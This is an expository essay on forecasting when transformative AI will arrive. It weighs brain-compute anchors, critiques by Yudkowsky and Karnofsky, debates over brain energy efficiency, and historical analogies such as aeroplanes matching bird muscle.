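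This record is good evidence about a period when researchers were short of computation. The upper bound, however, concerns a time when they have plenty and are more likely to be held back by some other shortage. For that period, the argument depends on Karnofsky's appeal to incentives and decades of effort, which is reasonable but gets no support from the estimate of the brain's computing power.

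### Why Cotra treated her median as central

If the only consideration were that transformative AI might need less computing power than brain-based estimates suggest, Cotra should have called her probabilities underestimates. In the passages Karnofsky quotes, she acknowledges this and says that some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers did consider them low. But she decided to treat them as "a rough central estimate."

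One reason is that several of the influences she left out push the other way. Besides dealing with regulation, a developer with enough computation might still have to wait for datasets or reliability tests. These effects can cancel. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the computation is affordable by some year, a 90% chance that the route whose cost was estimated works, and an 80% chance that everything else is ready. If these are independent, the chance that the route is available is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%. Adding a second, independent route raises the total to about 55% if that route has a 30% chance, but only to about 42% if it has a 10% chance. So the result can be above or below the original 50%, depending on numbers that nobody has measured.

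Her other reason is that she meant each anchor to represent more than the method she described. She assumed that many other methods, including ones nobody had thought of, would be about as difficult. To the extent that her distribution already includes those methods, adding them would count them twice.

Cotra admitted that she was weighing many considerations in her head and had not modelled them separately. In the AXRP interview, she said her estimates of the required training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She thought the uncertainty from everything outside the model was considerable, but smaller than that. Her median therefore rests on a judgement that the omitted influences roughly cancel. The argument that there may be a route that needs less compute supports the weaker conclusion that the date will probably not be much later.

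### The dilemma put to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky made two criticisms of Cotra's forecast that are difficult to combine. He denied that it gave even a soft upper bound, and he also said that it was predictably too late. In his dialogue, the imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy asks him to choose. If something like the costed route would work at about the estimated price, better methods can only make AI arrive sooner, so the forecast is too late but is also an upper bound. If our ignorance of how to build AI will instead make it much more expensive than estimated, the forecast is not a good upper bound, but it isn't predictably too late either.

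Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and now holds that we can learn very little from the biological estimate alone about when AI will arrive. Separately, he thinks Cotra's dates are too late, based on his own understanding of AI.

The revised position is consistent. Suppose somebody works out from a stranger's house number that the stranger is 70 years old. You can reject the calculation and still agree that 70 is probably an upper bound, because you have seen the stranger run. But after the revision, Yudkowsky can no longer argue that Cotra's dates are too late because she relies on biology. He has to argue it from his own view of AI, for which he declines to name a median year.

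He does offer a way to make some use of biology, although he considers it a clever argument for people who insist on a mistake. It places the computation needed for AI between the amount one brain uses and the amount all of evolution used. He suggests that in 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to get AI than to run an enormous evolutionary contest between programs, which would have taken perhaps 10^43 operations. Gradient descent then lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards that of a single brain, and further discoveries should lower it more. This gives a reason to expect that an estimate based on current methods will prove too high, but no way to tell how soon, because nobody knows when the discoveries will come.

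### How loose a bound can be and still help

The figure of 10^43 comes from a calculation of evolution's total computation, made in about 2006 by somebody Yudkowsky does not name, and he says he remembers the number only roughly. It is a hundred times Cotra's median for the evolution anchor, but the two are close enough for the argument. Yudkowsky says of the figure, "It's just not a relevant fact." He argues that human researchers will use computation so differently from evolution that there is no point in comparing the amounts, just as there is no point in using the brain's 20 watts to estimate how much power an AI will need.

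Karnofsky finds this hard to understand. He sees good reason to believe people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He agrees that 10^43 would be a poor median, and suspects the person who calculated it may have meant it as an upper bound. A commenter objected that even if the number is a valid bound, it is too large to help predict dates. The reply was that Cotra's model gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century even using the evolution anchor.

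The number's usefulness depends on what someone already believes. A person who expects AI within 20 years learns nothing from it. For a person with no idea how much computation AI might need, we can estimate the effect roughly. PaLM was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, which was not enough with the methods of 2022. If the requirement lies between 10^24 and 10^60 FLOP, and every order of magnitude is equally likely, each has a probability of just under 3%. Lowering the ceiling to 10^43 leaves 19 orders of magnitude, with a little over 5% each. This nearly doubles the chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough, although nobody will perform 10^43 operations for a long time.

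The weak point is the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. The fact that a crude method works at 10^43 does not show that another method works at 10^30, and a developer who had only a ten-trillionth of evolution's computation could not expect to get a proportional fraction of human intelligence. The bound matters most to people who doubted that any achievable amount of computation would be enough.

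In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) poses the question at a more practical scale. He imagines that researchers have the algorithms and ideas of 2020 but a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more computation. He describes some of what they could build and asks how likely they would be to produce some kind of transformative AI. He considers this a precise version of the most important disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive, which is whether more computation alone would be enough.

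At the 2020 price of about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a $1 million training run would have used 10^24 FLOP. A trillion times as much is 10^36 FLOP. The lifetime, short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome anchors all have medians below that, and together they hold 60% of Cotra's weight. Someone more confident might put the chance that 10^36 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI at 80%. If they spread that probability evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^36, the first six get 40%. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the largest training runs to grow very quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that. Together with cheaper computation and better algorithms, this would raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude in about ten years, so this person should have given transformative AI about a 40% chance of arriving by about 2030.

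They could avoid that conclusion by putting most of the 80% on the last six orders of magnitude, but they would need a reason to think that the first six were unlikely to be enough. Cotra's anchors give them one, because only the lifetime anchor has a median within the first six. The brain's figure then determines which part of the range is most likely, as well as setting a limit. This is justified only if the computation in a brain is a reasonable guide to the computation a machine will need.

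## Whether brains and machines use computation too differently to compare

Yudkowsky thinks the amount of computation in a brain is no guide to the amount a machine will need. In his view, this would be true even if Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain were exactly right, so better neuroscience would not help.

### The three-factor argument

His argument goes roughly like this:

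1. Developers can build human-level AI once the computing power they can get reaches the amount they need, and the amount they need depends on how much they know about building minds.
2. The date therefore depends on three factors: the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires.
3. Computing power follows a fairly steady trend. Nobody has a good way to measure the growth of the relevant knowledge, and we know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of it requires.
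4. Biology supplies one data point about a different process, which is how much computing power natural selection needed to produce a general intelligence by its own methods. This doesn't tell us either of the two missing factors.
5. So the brain's figure and a hardware trend cannot give a date. Ignorance of either missing factor is enough to ruin the forecast.

Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what people know by then about building minds, and R(K) the computing power they need with that knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when

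H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

H rises, and R falls because researchers rarely lose knowledge once they have it. Yudkowsky expects the two to meet eventually, so he can be confident that human-level AI will arrive while refusing to name a year.

A made-up example shows how little we can predict from the hardware trend alone. Suppose computing power grows tenfold every seven years, and developers start with ten orders of magnitude too little. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold every ten years, the gap closes in 41 years. If they cut it tenfold every three years, it closes in 21. If the gap is only five orders of magnitude, it closes in about 21 years if methods improve at the slower rate and about 10 if they improve at the faster one.

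Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict the date without knowing today's minimum.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, and Cotra's model includes every factor. Her anchors are estimates of how much computation transformative AI would have required with the knowledge of 2020. The main disagreement is over the fourth premise, and whether we can learn anything about that requirement from a brain.

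Yudkowsky argues that the brain can supply a base rate for AI only if the two are similar enough. He is answering a character he calls Humbali, who represents people who grant that the brain is a poor guide but still centre their forecast on it for lack of anything better. Yudkowsky says the computation transformative AI needs could be above or below the brain's figure, and he sees no reason to think these are equally likely. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky partly agrees. He says that Cotra's report gives no positive reason to change your mind if you already expect transformative AI soon on other grounds. He finds the report most useful for people who start from the ordinary intuition that such AI is nowhere close.

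### The 20-watt argument

Moravec estimates how much computing power the brain uses, works out when machines will have as much, and expects AI at about that time. Yudkowsky asks whether the same reasoning works for energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the reasoning would imply that human-level AI should also use about 20 watts, and that it will arrive when technology can supply computers with that much power. But computers in the 1940s already drew thousands of times more, so this way of reasoning isn't valid in general.

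The natural reply is that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Our bodies break down food to make ATP, a molecule that carries energy inside cells, and neurons use it to pump ions back across their membranes. A chip runs on electric current, which its transistors switch on and off. Yudkowsky answers that the same will be true of computation, and thinks the comparison seems more reasonable there only because we know less about it. Nobody understood how the brain uses its computation or how the first human-level AI would use its own, and he saw no reason to expect the two to be similar. He predicts that anyone who learned the details of both would find the comparison useless, and concludes that we should discount it now.

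That prediction could turn out to be wrong. If researchers found that brains and machines use similar methods, comparing their computation would become more reasonable. The watts example shows that comparing resources is not always valid, but a forecaster only needs the comparison to be valid for computation.

In one respect, energy is a better yardstick than FLOP/s, because a watt is the same thing in a brain and a chip. In a discussion under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a commenter called Max explains why FLOP/s is harder to compare. A computer's FLOP/s measures how many results it returns each second when given pairs of numbers. By that standard, a person who needs several minutes to multiply two numbers manages less than 0.008 FLOP/s. Counting the events at the person's synapses gives an enormously higher figure, but that figure doesn't correspond to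 any particular output. Carlsmith avoids the problem by asking how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, so his figure describes a program that nobody has written.

### Why computation might still be the better yardstick

Energy does not work as a measure of computation because the amount of computation done per joule has changed so much. ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s, drew about 150,000 watts and performed about 5,000 additions a second, or one for every 30 joules. Current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* That is an improvement of more than fourteen orders of magnitude.

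Computation is more closely related to ability than energy is, but the ability that a given amount of computation produces also changes over time. Yudkowsky's own rough estimate is that replacing evolutionary search with gradient descent reduced the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude. If changes of that size are typical, computation is not much better than energy for long-range forecasts. Cotra assumes that this requirement halves every two to three years, which is only a factor of ten every seven to ten years. At that rate, an estimate of it would remain useful for a decade or two.

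In reply to the 20-watt argument, Karnofsky says he would take a power-based forecast seriously if there were a sensible way to measure the power used for useful computing, excluding waste, if AI improved steadily as that power use rose, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation is a better measure, since the main benefit of more power would be more computation.

His other conditions involve biology. Machines would be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use. They would also be just starting to succeed at vision and speech recognition, which were probably important in evolution and which programmers had never managed to write out as explicit rules. AI would already have reached roughly insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use. Karnofsky evidently thinks something like these conditions holds for computation.

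The link between computation and performance supports forecasting from trends in compute, but it doesn't by itself justify using the brain's figure. A forecaster could plot the performance of AI systems against their training compute and extend the line without knowing anything about brains. To use the brain's figure, they need the matches with biology, which suggest that machines and nervous systems get roughly similar abilities from similar amounts of computation.

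Those matches are loose and disputed. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Moravec argues that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computing power as the brain should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, supercomputers should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Even a good match with insects would mainly be evidence about the computation needed to run a system. An insect inherits much of its ability, so we can infer little from the speed of its nervous system about how much training a machine would need.

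Karnofsky also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's computational efficiency, which depends on software, than its power efficiency, which depends on hardware.

In the comments on his reply, Adam Shimi describes evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs. He says a forecaster must show that the paths are connected before using one to predict the other. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience, answers that they are connected because engineers know about brains and borrow from them. Another commenter, evidently Karnofsky, argues that one process can provide a reasonable guess at the most that a very different process will need. He concedes that the comparison is not tight and that the case depends on intuitions that not everyone shares.

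### Shulman's case for compute

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks the argument about knowledge underrates hardware. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he describes AI progress as the result of computing power, research labour and time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he gives computing power "pride of place" in forecasting. More computing power also helps indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments and use methods that only work well on a large scale.

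Some of the evidence comes from a comparison Christiano commissioned between the chess program that won the 1995 world computer championship and a modern one. A team could have won that championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing power if it had modern software, or far less than a thousandth as much if it had modern hardware. By this measure, hardware had improved more. But the old software could hardly have played at the 2015 level on any amount of hardware, so software mattered more for reaching that level.

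Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that slow growth in the number of researchers does not mean slow growth in knowledge. Even a constant number of researchers can keep adding to knowledge. It would be hard to match GPT-3 by running a 1960s chatbot on a faster computer.

Yudkowsky's example of the Netflix Prize also shows that computing power is of limited use without the right methods. Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how people would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. A team today might train one larger model instead, but at the time teams had no standard way to improve a model by giving it much more computation. Computation became so valuable later partly because researchers learned how to use it.

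Shulman uses biology mostly to rule out extreme estimates. He thinks a system with less computation than an insect's brain is unlikely to be a general intelligence, and he uses evolution's total computation to reject extremely high estimates. He would spread the probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude between such limits. Spending on computation was rising quickly enough to cover many of them within a decade or so, so he had reason to put a good deal of probability on that period. This is a strong argument for including compute in a forecast, and it makes the estimate of the brain's computation somewhat useful as a rough limit, but it does little to show that a human brain's worth of computation is the most likely amount.

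### Could a mind need less computation than a brain?

Yudkowsky won't predict a date, but he is confident that one could in principle build a mind as capable as a human's with less computation than the brain uses. He gives several reasons.

Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, while a chip can perform about a billion steps in that time. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does in the time it takes to perceive something must need no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A machine that performs 1,000 steps a second one after another can imitate a machine that performs all 1,000 at once, by doing them in turn. The second machine often can't imitate the first, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

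So some things that take an enormous amount of parallel work in a brain should take little computation on a chip. Yudkowsky imagines writing a spreadsheet program for a computer that runs at 100 cycles a second. The program might need a billion processors to be usable, but this wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently take that much computation.

He sees a similar asymmetry in precision. Exact hardware can easily simulate noisy hardware, but a brain would need more synapses to add two 16-bit numbers exactly than a chip would need transistors.

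His remaining reason is that evolution has left the brain wasteful. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to perfectly efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and almost all life depends on it. Neurons are much younger, and they move thousands of ions in and out to send a signal. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Whatever makes humans generally intelligent is more recent still, so he doubts that the brain's software is even 1% efficient.

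In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell disputes the advantage of fast serial steps. Counting steps ignores the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory. He estimates that a purely serial computer ten centimetres across could do only a few billion operations a second if it constantly needed data from random places in its memory. Brains avoid most of this delay because a synapse both stores information and computes with it.

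He also calculates that one graphics chip from 2021 had enough arithmetic speed to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. About 1,000 chips would hold the network, and could run about 1,000 copies of it. FLOP/s alone can therefore be a misleading measure of the hardware a mind needs. Yudkowsky's point could still hold, because a serial method might need fewer operations even if it had to wait for data.

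### Is the brain close to physical limits?

Forethought's estimate of the physical limit offers a check on the figure of half a million. It starts from Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit and allows about ten erasures per low-precision FLOP. This puts the limit for conventional computing at about 3×10^19 FLOP per joule, or 6×10^20 FLOP/s for a 20-watt machine. That is 600,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, close to Yudkowsky's figure, but the ratio varies from 6,000 to 60 million across Carlsmith's main range. At his central estimate, the brain performs only about five times as many FLOP per joule as current chips do.

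Cannell argues that the practical limit is much tighter. At the bare minimum energy, random motion would flip a bit about half the time, so he thinks a reliable switch needs about 50 times as much. He assumes a synapse does something like multiplying two numbers with eight-bit precision, and that this takes about 100,000 charged particles. He also thinks signals must lose energy all along the brain's wiring. He estimates that the synapses and the wiring each need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, compared with the roughly 10 watts he thinks the brain uses. That would put the brain within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

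If this were right, it would support brain-based forecasts. Engineers would match the brain only when conventional chips had nearly stopped improving, and physical limits would require them to build something much like a brain to do it.

Critics found serious problems with the physics. The writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a device can recover some of the energy it uses to store a bit. Physics also does not require a computer to multiply the way a synapse does. The minimum energy for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's estimate was about 6,000. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive can drift through space without using any. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which cannot recover the energy, and agreed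 that he should say so more carefully.

Cannell's claim about wiring also held up poorly. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that chips could lose much less energy in their wires than they do. Another critic, spxtr, calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry a bit using about 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's supposed minimum. A thick cable is not a practical replacement for the wires on a chip, but the example shows that the minimum is not a law of physics.

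Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised a prize for checking Cannell's work, had once given a talk on Cannell's view. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he says the debate left him much more sceptical, though he calls his assessment a layman's.

Two physicists whom Carlsmith's organisation consulted also expected the brain to be far from Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel makes a similar point about the nerves that control muscles, and suggests that such a complicated system needs redundancy to work. Yudkowsky seems to have the better case on the thermodynamics.

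But energy probably won't decide when AI arrives. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell calculates that the world's power supply could run 250 million AIs even if each used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times what a brain uses. He says the bottleneck is chip production.

### Efficient hardware and efficient algorithms

The dispute over heat and wires is about the energy each operation needs, whereas the number of operations a mind needs depends on its algorithms. A new chip may use a thousandth of the energy an old one uses to run the same sorting program, though both perform the same number of operations. A better sorting method would reduce the number of operations on both chips.

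We therefore can't use Yudkowsky's figure of half a million to estimate how much less computation an AI could use. It supports his conclusion only by analogy. If evolution left neurons so wasteful, it probably didn't perfect the much newer algorithms that run on them. That seems reasonable, but we can't infer from it how wasteful the algorithms are.

*Brain Efficiency* mostly leaves software aside, though it argues that the brain's circuits are efficient, partly because people can recognise what they see in a few dozen steps. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argues that the brain uses a general learning method that is not especially hard to find, and that intelligence depends mostly on how much computation goes into training. He estimates that a person uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in 30 years, and predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4.

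Cannell admits that his argument about software is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. One critic objected that the software argument gives no reason to think the brain is near the limit for general reasoning, because a vision system with few steps could still be wasteful in other ways, and vision is only a small part of what people do.

Karnofsky takes a position between the two. He doesn't deny that software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's is possible, but he wouldn't bet on the first transformative AI having it if that AI arrives in the next few decades. Changing the model's size by a factor of 100 would move Cotra's date by about 10 to 17 years. Unless engineers find a much better method beforehand, the brain could still be a useful guide to the first transformative AI, even if it is a poor guide to what is ultimately possible.

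### Between one brain and all of evolution

For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky pictures the computation needed for transformative AI falling as knowledge grows, from evolution's total of about 10^43 operations towards the amount a single brain performs. At Carlsmith's central estimate, one brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over 32 years, which is 19 orders of magnitude less than evolution's total.

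He estimates that gradient descent saved about ten orders of magnitude, which would put the requirement now at around 10^33 FLOP, in the same range as Cotra's network anchors. He expects it to keep falling because computation costs money, which gives developers a strong incentive to look for cheaper methods.

Some past changes of method have increased the use of computation. Early chess programs searched through possible moves and needed no large training phase. Deep learning uses far more computation but requires programmers to understand less about the task. Yudkowsky thinks that, with deep learning, developers have already given up much of the knowledge they could do without, so he suspects the next advances will use more knowledge and less brute force.

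This picture is a poor basis for a forecast because it shows one large change, not a steady trend. If the requirement fell by ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2006, when deep learning was getting started, the remaining nine would take about 40 years at the same average rate. But someone making the same calculation in 2000 could not have known that the change was six years away, or that gradient descent would be behind it.

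Yudkowsky distrusts his own picture for this reason. Researchers may also have made discoveries that outsiders don't know about, so a forecaster can't be sure how much computing power transformative AI would require today. He thinks people often say an invention is fifty years away when it is only two.

He also doesn't think AI needs at least as much computation as a single brain. When he considers how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. A computer of that kind ran roughly 100 million instructions a second, about one ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

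## Birds, planes and other machines with a natural counterpart

Engineers have often built machines to do things that animals or plants already did. If such machines tended to arrive when engineers matched nature in some measurable resource, transformative AI might arrive when computers match the brain's computing power, even if it is not built like a brain. The usual example is powered flight, because aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

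### Engines and bird muscle

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) compares an argument about AI with one about flying machines, set in the late 1800s. In both, a character called Shorty expects success soon and another called Longs expects a long wait. Shorty thinks a flying machine mainly needs a strong, light engine. Once engines produce more power per kilogram than bird muscle, somebody should be able to work out the details within a few years. For AI, the equivalent point is when developers can train a neural network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. This is essentially the lifetime anchor before any upward adjustment.

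Longs answers that nobody knows what the key variables are. In the late 1800s, people could not explain how birds soared for long distances without flapping, or how they steered without crashing. Evolution had needed billions of generations to produce birds, so it seemed presumptuous to expect engineers to achieve flight soon after their engines were good enough.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before looking at any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of engines, mostly from before 1910, and plot their ratios by year. The ratio improved over time, and powered flight came around the time engines matched bird muscle.

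Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo thinks sources would have mentioned any engine far better than its rivals. Many of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. Kokotajlo guesses that about half of a locomotive's weight is something other than the engine, but the figures for the two best steam engines on the graph don't have this problem. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species, but doubling or halving it would barely change the graph.

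A friend told him that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented tirelessly. He concludes from the graph that this explains who invented the aeroplane, but that engines determined the decade in which it was invented. He calls flight only weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive when developers reach the brain-and-lifetime milestone. He wants someone to study many inventions with a natural counterpart, and says that if flight turned out to be typical, that would be strong evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon.

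### What else the first aeroplane needed

The physics of flight shows why engines mattered so much. In level flight, the wings must produce as much lift as the aeroplane weighs, and the engine must overcome the drag. The power it needs is

engine power = weight × speed ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency).

The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, or about 3,300 newtons. Suppose it flew at 13 metres a second, its wings produced six times as much lift as drag, and its propellers put 80% of the engine's power to use. It would need about 9 kilowatts, or 12 horsepower, roughly what the brothers' engine produced.

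If the wings had produced twice as much lift for the same drag, an engine of the same weight with half the power would have been enough. The power-to-weight ratio that engines needed therefore depended on the wings and propellers, and bird muscle does not appear in the formula. Bird muscle was a good guide presumably because birds have to satisfy the same formula, and natural selection is unlikely to give them far more power than they need.

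A good engine was also not enough to fly. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed about as much as the Wrights'. His aeroplane crashed into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and spent years learning to control gliders. This fits Kokotajlo's view that engines determined the decade of the first flight, while other skills determined who made it. But if control had taken another thirty years, engines would have matched bird muscle long before anybody flew.

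Kokotajlo argues that enough power would eventually have made up for the missing insights. He suggests that with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown a crude U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity would not have stabilised it. His general point still holds, since spare power lets designers use worse wings, but the example shows that having plenty of one resource does not always solve a different kind of problem.

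Hindsight is another difficulty. Kokotajlo chose his variable before seeing the data, which counts in his favour, but more than a century after the Wrights flew. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose between engine power, wing shape, control and perhaps several other things. For AI, Kokotajlo names size and training time as the key variables, but he deliberately leaves both terms vague and says in a footnote that he has not explained why these should be the right ones. Nobody has a formula for the computation needed for intelligence like the one above for the power needed for flight. Scaling laws come closest, but they predict how a network's errors shrink as it grows, and it is hard to tell from that when the network could do a scientist's job.

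Flight may also be an unusually easy case. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, with different anatomies, so it probably has many workable designs. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, which may mean that fewer designs work, or that few species had enough use for a large brain to justify the energy it uses.

### Where matching nature gives the wrong date

One reader of the essay drew the opposite lesson from nuclear fusion, whose natural counterpart is a star. A forecaster who took temperature as the key variable would have expected fusion power soon after laboratory plasmas became hotter than the Sun's core (about 15 million degrees). Physicists passed that temperature in the 1970s, but by 2020 nobody had built a fusion power station. A star's own weight holds its fuel together, while a reactor needs another way to confine it.

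With solar power, the forecast depends on which measure is used to compare panels with plants. Many land plants turn about 1% of the sunlight they receive into biomass, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). A silicon cell that Bell Labs demonstrated in 1954 turned about 6% into electricity, but the price of solar panels then had to fall at least a hundredfold before they became a common source of power. Panels still take longer than plants to repay the cost of making them, so a forecaster who waited for them to match plants on that measure would have missed the spread of solar power.

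Flight has the same problem. Engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle around the time of the Wrights, but aeroplanes still use energy less efficiently than birds, as Kokotajlo notes, citing a comparison by the research group AI Impacts. A forecaster who expected aeroplanes to arrive only when machines matched birds' energy efficiency would have missed their invention.

Dialysis machines became reasonably economical in the 1960s, though they use far more energy than the kidneys they replace. Because they plug into a wall, this inefficiency only makes them more expensive to run. An aeroplane, by contrast, has to lift its own engine, so it cannot fly if the engine produces too little power for its weight.

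An AI's energy use seems closer to the dialysis case. According to a comment under *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a machine could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. That would be 200 kilowatts, or $10 an hour at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Training compute is more of a constraint, because a training run can be too expensive for anyone to attempt. But a developer can get more compute by spending more or waiting longer, and nothing special happens when the total reaches a brain's. The brain's figure would be comparable to bird muscle only if far less compute could not produce the necessary abilities at all.

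### Complexity as evidence of difficulty

Longs also lists ways brains differ from artificial networks. Brains seem to learn by a different rule, their glia and the chemistry inside their cells may matter, and their healthy regions can take on new functions after an injury. Many people conclude from such lists that AI must be a long way off, but Kokotajlo thinks the brain's complexity is almost no evidence for this, because evolution would have made brains complex whether or not AI was difficult to build.

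He imagines that a simple network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. That training would take a hundred times the computation of one human life, or about 10^26 FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate. He thinks human brains would look no simpler in such a world.

A brain ten times as large would use ten times as much energy, make moving about harder, and be hard to fit through the birth canal. Evolution would therefore favour intricate arrangements that get the same abilities from a smaller brain. A childhood ten times as long would give predators many more chances, so it is better to be born with some instincts than to learn everything. Evolution is already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding such refinements takes little extra searching.

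Some of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability. An animal that could learn anything but had no drive to survive and reproduce would leave few descendants, so much of the brain's inherited structure may be there to give the animal the right goals. Evolved things also tend to puzzle people even when simple machines can do the same job. Before the Wrights, for example, people watched buzzards glide from one horizon to the other, but few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways.

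Suppose, for example, that someone thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If brains were certain to be complex in the hard case and 99% likely to be complex in the easy case, learning that brains are complex should raise their probability that AI is hard to build from 50% to only about 50.3%.

This is a good reply to people who infer difficulty from complexity, though it gives no reason to think that AI is easy. It also doesn't apply to the brain's size. A large brain is such a burden that a much smaller one with the same abilities would probably have evolved if evolution could have reached such a design. So even if we ignore the brain's intricacy, the amount of computation it does is some evidence of how much its abilities require, at least with designs that evolution could reach.

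### The test for a missing feature

Kokotajlo accepts that pointing to a feature AI lacks can be a good argument. But he says that anyone who makes it has to show both that transformative AI probably needs the feature and that developers won't work out how to provide it fairly soon after they can make AI large enough and train it for long enough.

Many features of birds fail the first condition because aeroplanes did not need to flap, soar, take off from rough ground or use energy as efficiently as birds do. Control in the air meets the first condition but fails the second, since aeroplanes needed it and the Wrights worked it out in time. Kokotajlo thinks the second condition is usually hard to meet because developers can search for designs more efficiently than evolution did, make the problem easier by using larger networks, and borrow ideas from biology.

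He sketches one argument, about learning from little data, that would meet both conditions if its claims were true. He calls it a good argument but is not yet convinced, partly because he suspects that in 1895 someone could have made equally plausible arguments about energy efficiency and flight control.

The test is useful, but applying it to one feature at a time can make a sceptic's case look weaker than it is, because several features that are each unlikely to delay AI can together make a delay much more likely. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of being necessary and, if it is, a 40% chance of staying out of reach for a long time. It then has a 20% chance of delaying AI. If there are five such features and they are independent, the chance that at least one causes a delay is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. They are unlikely to be independent, since larger networks might provide several of them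 at once, so the true figure should be lower.

### How much worse are human designs?

If engineers usually do a job less efficiently than nature does, a machine might need more computation than a brain. Cotra's estimate includes a penalty for this. Astral Codex Ten traces part of this penalty to comparisons by Paul Christiano, who estimated how much more energy or mass man-made devices need for the same performance. He thought they were typically two to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts, and that manufacturing costs added another two to four. He did not claim that his sample was representative.

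| Device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Device compared with nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | Energy to run | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy to run | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move | Animals that move | Energy to run | 100 times worse |
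| V100 graphics chip | Brain | FLOP per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Brain | Energy to make | 10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Time to repay the cost of making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into fuel | Liver storing fat | Time to repay the cost of making it | 100 times worse |

Most of these figures are quick estimates, and some are unreliable. A dialysis machine draws two to three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which Christiano averages to 170 watts. He had no figure for the kidneys' power use, so he guessed half a watt from their share of body weight, about 0.5%. By that estimate the machine uses 340 times as much power as the kidneys, which he rounds up to 1,000 in his summary. But kidneys use a lot of energy for their size. Physiologists usually put their share of the body's resting energy use at about 7%, or between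 five and six watts, so the machine would use only about 30 times as much.

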